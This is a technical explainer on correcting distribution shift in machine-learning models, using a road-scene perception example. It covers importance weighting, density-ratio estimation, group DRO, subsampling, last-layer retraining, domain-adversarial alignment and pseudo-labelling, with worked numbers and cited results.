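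With enough data, the fitted model provably approaches the function in its model class that is closest to the true one. Closeness is measured on the training mix if the examples are weighted equally, and on the deployment mix if they have importance weights. If the class contains the true function, both fits approach it and weighting is unnecessary. Shimodaira's distinction therefore still applies to flexible models, though it matters less as the class grows.

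In one set of simulations, training inputs were centred on 0 and deployment inputs on 1.5, with some overlap. When the true curve was smooth, a flexible model did slightly better without importance weights. When the curve was almost a sudden step, which the smooth model class does not contain, weighting reduced the error. The class can still approximate a step arbitrarily closely, so this benefit should shrink with more data and a weaker smoothness penalty. When the model was a straight line, weighting clearly helped even on the smooth curve.

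It is hard to know in advance whether a neural network is flexible enough. Networks that fit all their training data often end up almost unaffected by the weights. A smaller network, or one trained only briefly, may still have to trade accuracy on slow scenes against accuracy on fast ones, as the line did.

Weighting also doesn't replace collecting data. A weight of 8 gives 50 fast scenes the total influence of 400, but the network still trains on only 50 different scenes. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the group's own count stays at 50.

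### Partial weighting

A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (full importance weights). Shimodaira found that for moderate sample sizes the best λ lies between these extremes. The table applies different powers to the running example and to the straight-line fit. The last column shows the line's error with unlimited training data, so it contains no random error.

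| Power λ | Weight on slow scenes | Weight on fast scenes | Fast share of total weight | Effective size of 1,000 scenes | Line's squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 9% | 967 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 2.83 | 16% | 804 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 4.76 | 26% | 516 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 8.00 | 40% | 279 | 0.21 |

Taking the square root of the weights achieves 83% of the possible improvement and keeps 80% of the effective sample size. Raising the exponent from 0.75 to 1 removes almost half of the remaining effective sample size and hardly improves the result. The numbers will differ for other problems, but the first part of the correction usually reduces the effective sample size the least.

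Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, describe partial weighting as one path from the training distribution to the deployment distribution. Another path uses the relative weight

q(x) / [λ × p(x) + (1 − λ) × q(x)]

which can never exceed 1 / (1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, fast scenes get a weight of 1.78, and even a case that training almost never contained would get at most 2. Kimura and Hino combine both paths into a family with two adjustable numbers, which they choose by automated search.

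A cruder approach is to cap the weights at some maximum. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that if the cap rises at the right rate as the dataset grows, the error can fall almost as fast as with bounded weights. But when Cortes and colleagues tried capping on a two-dimensional problem, it had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. Grouping examples with similar weights and giving each example its group's average weight worked better than using the original weights.

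### Estimating the weights

The weights so far have been exact, but in practice a developer has to estimate them, which requires inputs from deployment but no labels. The simplest way is to sort scenes into strata and compare each stratum's share in deployment with its share in training, as in the running example. This works only if the sorting is reliable. If the software that measures speed underestimates fast motion, it will undercount fast scenes and give them too little weight.

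Without strata, one could estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) warn that this tends to perform poorly because densities are hard to estimate. Division magnifies the estimation error where the training density is small, which is where the rare cases are. Researchers have developed three ways to avoid estimating the densities separately.

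The developer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs, using equal numbers of each. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)). When c(x) is close to 1, small errors in it cause large errors in the weight. If fast scenes make up 40% of deployment inputs and 5% of training inputs, an ideal classifier would give a fast scene a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89, for a weight of 8. A classifier that gave 0.95 would produce a weight of 19, and one that gave 0.99 would produce a weight of 99.

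**Kernel mean matching** chooses weights that make the weighted average of the training inputs' features equal to the average in deployment. If the only feature were whether a scene is fast, the weighted share of fast scenes would have to be 40%, which gives weights of 8 and 0.63 again. A kernel, which measures similarity between inputs, lets the method match a very large number of features without listing them.

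**Direct ratio estimation** fits a function r(x) to the ratio itself. The method of Sugiyama and colleagues builds r(x) from bumps centred on deployment inputs, then adjusts their heights to bring the reweighted training distribution as close as possible to the deployment distribution. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) instead use least squares, minimising the average squared difference between r(x) and the true ratio w(x) over the training distribution. Expanding the square gives the training average of r(x)², minus twice the training average of w(x) × r(x), plus a constant. By the weighting identity, the second average equals the deployment average of r(x), which the developer can estimate from unlabelled deployment inputs without knowing w(x).

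### Raw images and learned features

All three methods need training and deployment inputs that overlap enough to compare. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, illustrate the problem with two groups of examples drawn from bell curves with means m and −m and standard deviation 1. The true ratio is exp(2mx), so a simple classifier should learn a slope of 2m. But if no example falls on the other group's side of the midpoint, the classifier can separate the groups perfectly, and training pushes the slope towards infinity. With m = 3 and 100 examples from each group, the groups are perfectly separable at least 76% of the time. The number of examples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with m².

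A network can easily tell the two collections apart from raw images. Images from a second camera may differ slightly in colour, noise or compression, and the network could use any of these differences. Nearly every training image would then get a weight close to zero, even if none of the differences affects the right answer.

Kernel methods struggle with raw images for a different reason, which is that they usually measure similarity by the distance between pixel values. Moving a car ten pixels sideways can change that distance more than replacing the car with a van. The bumps in direct ratio estimation depend on the same distances, so on raw images they are a poor guide to which scenes are alike.

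Even exact weights would be of little use if many small shifts accumulated. If an image has 10,000 independent pixels, each shifted by 0.05 standard deviations as in the blog's example, the average squared weight is about 1.0025 per pixel. These averages multiply across pixels to about 72 billion, so an effective sample size of one would take roughly that many images. Real pixels are strongly related to each other, so the true figure is smaller, but this multiplication is why high-dimensional inputs are so difficult.

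Mapping inputs to learned features can bring the two distributions closer together. Choi and colleagues train an invertible network on a mixture of both datasets, which maps the examples into one compact region. Because each input maps to its own point, the density ratio at that point is exactly the ratio at the original input. This gave more accurate ratios on a two-dimensional test problem. They also report gains from reweighting synthetic training examples for a handwritten-character classifier, though handwritten characters are much simpler than road scenes.

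Importance weights can instead be computed from a pretrained image network's features, which discard much of the detail. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) does this with ResNet-34 to choose among generated images. When several inputs share the same features, the weight on those features is the average of the inputs' own weights. This averaging never increases the mean squared weight, so the effective sample size rises or stays the same. If the features don't capture differences between cameras, those differences no longer affect the weights.

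Features can also discard information that matters. If a network's features are the same for fast and slow scenes, every scene gets a weight of about 1 and the shift isn't corrected. The same features may then also have different right answers in training and deployment, as with the smudge that could be a pedestrian or a signpost. A team that knows the deployment mix can check for this by adding up the weights on its fast training scenes, which should come to about 40% of the total.

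Better estimators may not solve the problem for rare cases, whose weights are the largest and rest on the fewest examples. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work still assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly. Neither assumption suits rare cases.

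## Why does weighting often lose its effect in large neural networks?

A large network can usually learn the right answer for every example in its training set, and importance weights then have little effect on training. Suppose that in the running example the network gets all 950 slow and all 50 fast training scenes right, with a loss near zero on each. Multiplying the loss on the fast scenes by eight still leaves it near zero. The 30% error on fast scenes occurs on new ones, which the training loss doesn't measure. The weights are still useful for correcting test results.

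### Cats and dogs with weights up to 256

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starting points, each for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

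Early in training, the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs followed the weights. The effect then faded, and by the end of training the share had no clear relation to the weights. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same classification, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random start. The weights therefore mattered about as little as the random start. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine networks, which remove some random disagreement.

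The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 to settle, so weighting may well still have an effect after a short training run.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, preserved part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, did not. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, weighting still had some effect after 1,000 epochs, but it had none when they removed the normalisation. They could only speculate about the reason.

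*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights up to 128:1. By about epoch 230, the share of test images classified as dogs had converged to one half regardless of the weights. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect when the training set was balanced. When the classes were imbalanced, which is when a team would want weights, it made no difference.

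These experiments weighted whole classes, so they concern label shift. Vo also tried covariate shift, by training networks to separate animals from vehicles after changing the ratio of cats to dogs or of cars to trucks. All the networks scored about 50.3%, including one trained without any shift. Guessing would score about the same, and the task should be easier than telling cats from dogs, so the set-up probably had a fault and the result is not evidence about covariate shift.

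### The maximum-margin solution

Classifiers usually learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss or its multiclass version. Let z be the model's score in favour of the right answer, which is positive when the model is right. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the scores up even after every answer is right.

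In a linear classifier, z equals R × m, where R is the overall size of the parameters and m is the example's distance from the decision boundary. Only the direction of the parameters affects the boundary, but R keeps growing. With a weight w, the loss on an example is approximately

w × e^(−R × m) = e^(−R × (m − ln(w) / R))

Multiplying an example's loss by w has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w) / R. For a weight of 8, that distance is about 1 when R is 2, and about 0.01 when R is 200. As R grows, the shift shrinks toward zero and the boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

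*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) offers a quicker explanation. A weight of 8 is equivalent to eight copies of the same example. Eight copies are no nearer to the boundary than one, so the maximum-margin solution doesn't change.

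Two training examples, a signpost at −1 on a line and a pedestrian at +1, are enough to show the process. The model classifies an example at position x as a pedestrian when a × x + b is positive. Training starts from a = b = 0 with a step size of 0.01.

| Training steps | Boundary, equal weights | Boundary, weight of 8 on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.17 |
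| 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.10 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

The weight first pushes the boundary more than halfway from the centre to the signpost, and then the boundary drifts back. It has not quite returned even after a million steps, so the theory describes the position that training approaches, and a real training run may stop before reaching it.

An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing, so the boundary settles before it gets back to the centre. Adding (μ/2) × (a² + b²) to the total loss leaves the boundary at −0.27 if μ is 0.1 and at −0.13 if μ is 0.001. Regularisation puzzled Byrd and Lipton as a remedy because the strength of the correction then depends on μ, which has nothing to do with the deployment mix, and they knew of no principled way to choose μ.

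Networks that predict quantities, such as the displacement of a pixel, often use a squared error instead. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for that loss. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. But each training step only adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits every example. Training therefore ends at the same parameters whatever the weights, though the weights affect the intermediate steps.

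Zhai and colleagues trained a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters. They extended their proof of this result to very wide neural networks, and to example weights that change during training as long as each one settles at a value above zero. They also proved that a regularization penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

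### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group currently does worst. It needs no forecast of the deployment mix. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do this by updating a weight for each group throughout training:

new weight of group g ∝ old weight × exp(ν × loss on group g)

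where ν sets the speed. With ν = 0.01, if the loss on fast scenes stays 1.0 above the loss on slow ones, the relative weight of fast scenes multiplies by 2.7 every 100 updates.

The Waterbirds benchmark was made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can score well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the worst group is the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy.

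| Training | Average, unweighted | Average, group DRO | Worst group, unweighted | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard penalty | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

In the first row, both networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. Group DRO still gained 17 points there, which is consistent with an effect that fades slowly. It gained nothing on CelebA, where the network had to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrity faces (41.1% for both).

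The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. It stopped the network from fitting all the training data, so reducing errors on some groups meant accepting more on others. Under this penalty, unweighted training got only 36% of the rare group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5% right, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Regularisation without group weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% under the penalty and to 6.7% under early stopping, so a team that adds regularisation alone could do far worse on its rare cases than if it had changed nothing.

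Accuracy also drops more from training to test images in small groups. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C / √n to each group's loss, where n is its number of training examples and C is a constant the developer tunes. In the running example, the added term would be 4.4 times as large for the 50 fast scenes as for the 950 slow ones.

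### Heavier tails, margins and adjusted scores

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so a weight w produces a shift of only ln(w) / R. They replace the exponential tail with 1 / z^α, which shrinks much more slowly. In the signpost and pedestrian example, a weight of 8 with α = 1 then keeps the boundary at −0.33 however long training lasts.

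That leaves the pedestrian twice as far from the boundary as the signpost, because the ratio of their distances is the cube root of the weight, 8. A ratio of eight would take a weight of 512. In their theory of imbalanced classes, Wang and colleagues similarly find that the weight that works is roughly the cube of the imbalance.

Other methods change the scores instead of the weights. The label-distribution-aware margin loss sets a wider margin for rarer classes, in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples in the class, so a class with 50 examples gets about 2.1 times the margin of a class with 950. Logit adjustment adds a constant to each class's score during training, depending on how common the class is. Both corrections are additive, and when the loss has an exponential tail, adding a constant c to a score z acts as a weight, since e^(−(z + c)) = e^(−c) × e^(−z). In theory,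 their effect therefore fades too. Multiplying the scores by a different factor for each class has a lasting effect.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on two small image tasks, training every network until it fitted all its training images. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. The other was to classify hair colour using 2% of CelebA, where the smallest group had 33 images. Both test sets were balanced, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

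| Method | Cats and dogs, average | Faces, average | Faces, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 60.5 | 79.6 | 43.1 |
| Importance weights | 57.8 | 79.3 | 43.1 |
| Discarding common examples until balanced | 58.5 | 82.3 | 72.1 |
| Wider margins for rare classes | 58.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Logit adjustment (additive) | 66.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Class-dependent factors (multiplicative) | 60.2 | not tested | not tested |
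| Additive and multiplicative together | 69.3 | 82.6 | 51.3 |
| Heavier tail, amplified weights | 67.3 | 82.4 | 53.3 |
| Group DRO | not tested | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| Group DRO with heavier tail | not tested | 86.7 | 66.5 |

Importance weights with the usual loss did not help on either task, as the theory predicts. But additive adjustment did much better than multiplicative adjustment, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The additive corrections may have been large enough that their effect had not faded when training stopped.

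Tuning had as much effect as the choice of method. The combined additive and multiplicative loss scored 58.6% on cats and dogs with the settings its inventors recommended, and 69.3% after a wider search. Discarding data gave the best worst-group score on faces, but the standard error was 8.6 points, so it is not clearly better than group DRO.

Early stopping often improved accuracy more than changing the loss did. On the face task, stopping at the best weighted validation score raised average accuracy with the ordinary weighted loss from 79.3% to 84.9%. Switching to a heavier-tailed loss with the same weights, but without early stopping, raised it only to 80.7%.

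### Discarding common examples

Subsampling discards examples of the common groups until the groups are balanced. This is equivalent to giving the discarded examples a weight of zero, which the proofs exclude. It can remove the examples nearest the boundary, which moves the maximum-margin solution. Byrd and Lipton found that changing the number of cats or dogs in training clearly affected the trained network's predictions, and that weighting did not undo this effect.

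*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks had a higher worst-group error with reweighting and a lower one with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

The drawback of subsampling is that it discards much of the data. If a team has 950 slow scenes and 50 fast ones, matching a deployment mix of 60% slow and 40% fast means keeping only 75 slow scenes and discarding the other 875. Balancing the four Waterbirds groups at 56 images each would use less than 5% of the training set.

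Even so, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing classes and groups, by either subsampling or reweighting, matched the best specialised methods and was faster, with no extra settings to tune. They report that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. This may explain why reweighting still worked in their tests, because picking the version of a network with the best worst-group score can amount to early stopping.

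### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can avoid discarding data for most of the network by balancing only the data used to refit its last layer. In the method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the developer trains the whole network without weighting the examples, then freezes everything except the final linear layer, which turns the learned features into an answer. The developer then refits that layer on a small separate set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

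Refitting the last layer can't add new features, so it helps only if the network already learned useful ones for the rare group during ordinary training. The Waterbirds network, for example, may represent the bird's shape well enough but rely too heavily on the background to classify it, and a new last layer can correct that.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They conclude that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

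### Learning the weights during training

The previous section recommended estimating weights from learned features instead of raw images. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* that this is circular, because good weights require features from a well-trained classifier, which itself requires good weights under a shift. Features from an unweighted network are biased towards the training mix, and in their tests weights based on them were only slightly better than weights estimated without a feature extractor.

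Their solution alternates between the two steps. For each small batch of training examples, they pass the batch and a few labelled deployment examples through the current network, choose weights that make the two sets match in their features or their losses, and update the network with those weights. They report that this compares favourably with other methods on three datasets. But Zhai's proof still applies to weights that change in this way if they settle above zero and the network eventually fits all the training examples.

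Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, avoid that outcome by learning weights only for the last layer. They train the network on about 90% of the data, freeze its features, and fit a new last layer to the remaining 10%, which the network has not already memorised. For each of these held-out examples, they estimate how a slightly larger weight would change the loss on each group in a small labelled target set:

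effect of example i ≈ −g_target · H⁻¹ · g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the example's own loss, g_target is the gradient of the group's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that increasing the example's weight should reduce the group's loss. The method adjusts the weights, giving the most influence to groups on which the model does badly, then refits the layer and repeats. An L2 penalty gives the layer a single finite solution, which depends on the weights.

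When Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled up to 40% of the held-out images, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all the mislabelled images from rare groups received weights near zero. The method partly solves the earlier problem of telling mistakes from useful rare examples, but it requires a small target set with reliable labels.

They also compiled worst-group accuracies (in percent) for many methods, including these:

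| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | Nowhere | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Drawing equally from each group | Training and validation sets | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced groups | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Last-layer retraining, learned weights | Validation set | 92.9 | 87.0 |
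| Last-layer retraining, groups guessed from disagreement between models | Nowhere | 93.0 | 83.9 |

The four best methods on Waterbirds score within two points of each other, and a team would do nearly as well with a far simpler choice of weights or groups. Unweighted training scores 74.9% here but 60.0% in Sagawa's experiments, so differences in the training recipe alone can change the score by 15 points. The methods also lower accuracy outside the worst group, and Qiao and colleagues report that theirs reduces average accuracy.

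### When unweighted training does as well

Results on applied datasets are less encouraging. Zhai and colleagues cite two broad comparisons, including Koh's WILDS benchmark, where in most cases neither reweighting nor DRO improved on unweighted training. They report that this held even with early stopping. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai still writes that heuristics such as reweighting "usually do not work as expected" under a shift.

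The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but those datasets suit the methods unusually well. In Waterbirds, a single known shortcut causes most of the errors, and the group labels mark exactly where it fails. A team that knows its detector confuses wet roads with standing water is in a similar position. If the errors have many causes, or the labelled groups (such as hospitals or cities) don't match where the errors occur, weighting the groups helps much less.

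### Detectors that never fit their training data

A detector trained on millions of road images with inconsistent labels may never fit them all, and then the proofs don't apply. Weighting should then have a lasting effect, as it did for the straight line in the previous section. Vo tested this on a small example with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. After 10,000 epochs, logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, still gave different answers for different weights, while a small neural network that could separate the crescents did not.

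Noisy labels alone don't guarantee that weighting will keep its effect. Byrd and Lipton switched 5% of the cat and dog labels, and the weights still made no meaningful difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. The effect depends on whether the network has enough capacity and training time to fit the noise in its dataset.

All of these experiments used classifiers, mostly on small datasets, so applying their results to detectors is an inference. Detectors may also be in a state that the proofs don't cover, where the network has memorised its few rare examples but still makes errors on the many common ones. Suppose the average training loss is 0.001 on fast scenes and 0.1 on slow ones. With the weights from the running example, fast scenes contribute 0.05 × 8 × 0.001 = 0.0004 to the total loss, and slow scenes contribute 0.95 × 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.06. Fast scenes then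 make up less than 1% of the loss, even though their weight is almost 13 times as large.

A developer can check for this by measuring the error on fast training scenes separately. If it is close to zero while the error on new fast scenes is 30%, larger weights are unlikely to help, and the developer can either combine the weights with stronger regularisation or add more fast scenes. If the training error is also high, weights may still have an effect. The developer can test this directly, using Byrd and Lipton's comparison, by training two networks with the weights and two without, and checking whether the weights change the answers on fast scenes more than a new random start does.

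## Can unlabelled data from deployment close the gap?

Recording millions of deployment images costs a company far less than labelling them. Importance weighting uses these images only to decide how much each labelled training example should count, whereas unsupervised domain adaptation uses them to change the network.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that motivates much of this work. It covers problems with two possible answers and applies to any model from a given class, such as all networks of one design:

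deployment error ≤ training-side error + distance + joint error

The training-side error is the model's error on new inputs from the training distribution, which is 3.4% in the running example.

Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs, and that fraction can differ between training and deployment. The distance is the largest such difference for any pair of models. If the settings differ only in their share of fast scenes, the distance can't exceed 35 points. It would reach 35 points if some pair disagreed on every fast scene and on no slow one. Differences between the settings that don't affect any model's answers don't increase the distance.

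The joint error is the lowest sum of error on the training mix and error in deployment that any single model in the class achieves. The improved model from the first section had errors of 3.45% on the training mix and 6.6% in deployment, so the joint error here is at most 10.05%.

The bound then comes to 3.4% + 35% + 10.05%, or about 48%, while the true deployment error is 13.2%. The bound is this loose because it allows for a model that gets all the additional fast scenes wrong. Having a finite number of unlabelled images adds a fourth term, which shrinks as the number grows.

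### Which terms need deployment labels

A developer can measure the training-side error on held-out training data. Estimating the distance takes only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gets a share e of a balanced test set wrong, the estimated distance is 1 − 2e. In the running example, the best rule is to guess "deployment" for every fast scene and "training" for every other scene. This rule is wrong on 5% of training scenes and 60% of deployment scenes, or 32.5% on average, which gives 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 again. In general, the estimate can be lower than the distance used in the bound.

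Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product, then tested it on reviews of clothing. The estimated distance correlated well with the loss on clothing. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 50%, so the bound was too loose to be a useful estimate of the error. A perception team could use the estimated distance to rank candidate training sets by how close they are to deployment.

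The joint error can't be measured without deployment labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a team with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a model. They ignored the joint error for product reviews, because a word like "waste" is negative whatever the product. Ignoring it would be a mistake for two sets of street images whose annotators draw boxes by different rules.

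Later bounds replace the joint error with the average difference between the correct answers in training and deployment. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference is undefined when some deployment inputs never occur in training, since those inputs have no training answer. They instead pair each training input with nearby deployment inputs and compare the answers within pairs. This measure can be estimated from labelled samples, so it is more useful for diagnosing a shift than for adapting to one with unlabelled data.

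### Aligning features with an adversary

The bound suggests a strategy, which is to choose features that look the same in both settings and so reduce the distance. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does this with a network in three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses the numbers to give the answer, and a domain classifier uses them to guess whether the image came from training or deployment. Training repeats these steps:

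1. The feature extractor processes a batch of labelled training images and unlabelled deployment images.
2. The label predictor learns from the training images and their labels.
3. The domain classifier learns to separate the two groups.
4. The feature extractor changes in the direction that helps the label predictor and hinders the domain classifier.

The last step needs only one unusual component, a gradient reversal layer in front of the domain classifier. This layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the classifier by a negative number, so the resulting update makes the two groups harder to separate. The method is usually called DANN, after *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). CORAL, a simpler related method, has no adversary and penalises differences between the two groups' feature means and covariances.

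There is a good argument for trying alignment. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that high-dimensional inputs often contain information that separates the two settings but is irrelevant to the answer. One example is the slight colour difference between two cameras, which disrupted importance weighting on raw images. Alignment trains the network to discard this kind of information.

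### How alignment can force errors

Alignment reduces the distance and the training-side error, but it can increase the joint error without anyone noticing. Suppose 50% of training images and 90% of deployment images contain a pedestrian. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both settings, the label predictor must output "pedestrian" for the same share of images in both. If it is also perfect on the training distribution, that share is 50%, so it mislabels at least 40% of deployment images. A network without alignment might have labelled them all correctly.

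*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in general, when alignment is perfect and there is no error on the training distribution, the deployment error is at least the difference between the shares of positive cases in training and deployment.

For rare cases, the error can be much higher than this average. If cyclists are 1% of road users in training and 5% in deployment, the forced error is only 4%. But the network labels just 1% of road users in deployment as cyclists, so it misses at least four out of five cyclists.

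Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, extend the result to imperfect alignment and imperfect classifiers:

training-side error + deployment error ≥ ½ × (label distance − feature distance)²

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The inequality applies when the labels are further apart than the features, and better alignment then raises the minimum total error. The bound is weak in the pedestrian example, where it gives a minimum total error of only about 7%, compared with 40% from counting the answers directly. It is still useful because it applies even when the alignment is incomplete, as it always is in practice.

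Alignment can also fail when the label shares are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and deployment inputs between 1 and 2. The right answer is "yes" in the upper half of the training range and in the lower half of the deployment range, so a rule that answers "yes" only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in both settings. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the deployment inputs aligns them, so that both fill the range from 0 to 1, but the right answers are now opposite. Any rule that is right in one setting is then wrong in the other. A perception network could similarly match pedestrians at night to signposts by day, and nobody could detect the error from the unlabelled images alone.

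Zhao and colleagues also ran DANN on three collections of handwritten and street-number digits, in which the digits appear in different proportions. In all four transfers, accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy kept improving. A developer would need labels from the new collection to know when to stop training.

Fast motion poses a similar problem. If 5% of training scenes and 40% of deployment scenes are fast, aligning their features means giving most fast deployment scenes the same features as slow training scenes. The features then lose information about speed, which may not matter for naming objects but is essential for estimating motion.

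Wu and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that every deployment feature also occurs in training and that the ratio of its deployment frequency to its training frequency doesn't exceed a set maximum. A maximum of 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5) allows a perfect classifier in the pedestrian example, while fast scenes would need a maximum of 8, their importance weight. However, the change in feature frequencies can then raise deployment error by as much as (maximum ratio − 1) × training-side error, which is 7 × 3.4% = 24 points in the running example. The network could also still match pedestrians to signposts.

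### Training on pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction that a developer treats as a true label. In the basic method, the developer trains a network on the labelled data, runs it on unlabelled deployment images, keeps its high-confidence predictions as labels, and trains on both sets. The developer repeats the process with the improved network.

A network can learn from its own labels partly because the images are altered. FixMatch takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy. If the network recognises a van in light rain, it may learn to recognise the same van with the contrast reduced and a corner missing. Noisy Student also uses altered images, but it works in long rounds. A teacher network finishes training before it labels anything, and a student then trains fully on those labels before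 it becomes the next teacher.

Pseudo-labels can also correct scattered mistakes. If a network recognises 90% of the vans in a new city, training on its own predictions as labels may help it recognise the other 10%. But if it recognises only 30% of the strollers, the same process tends to make it misclassify more of them.

In the running example, fast scenes cause 91% of the errors in deployment, so they would also have 91% of the false labels. Keeping only high-confidence predictions removes some of these false labels, but it also removes fast scenes. If 90% of slow scenes and 40% of fast ones pass the threshold, the share of fast scenes drops from 40% in deployment to 23% in the pseudo-labelled set. The remaining fast scenes are those that were already easy for the network and those it labelled wrongly with high confidence.

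The arithmetic is worse for a rare class. Among 10,000 objects, let 100 be strollers, of which the network recognises 30. If it also labels 1% of everything else "stroller", that adds 99 false ones, and only 23% of its stroller labels are right. Meanwhile, the 70 strollers it missed enter the training set as background or as something else, and the network learns to keep ignoring them. (The next section returns to this with automatic labels for large vehicles.)

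### Adapting while the system runs

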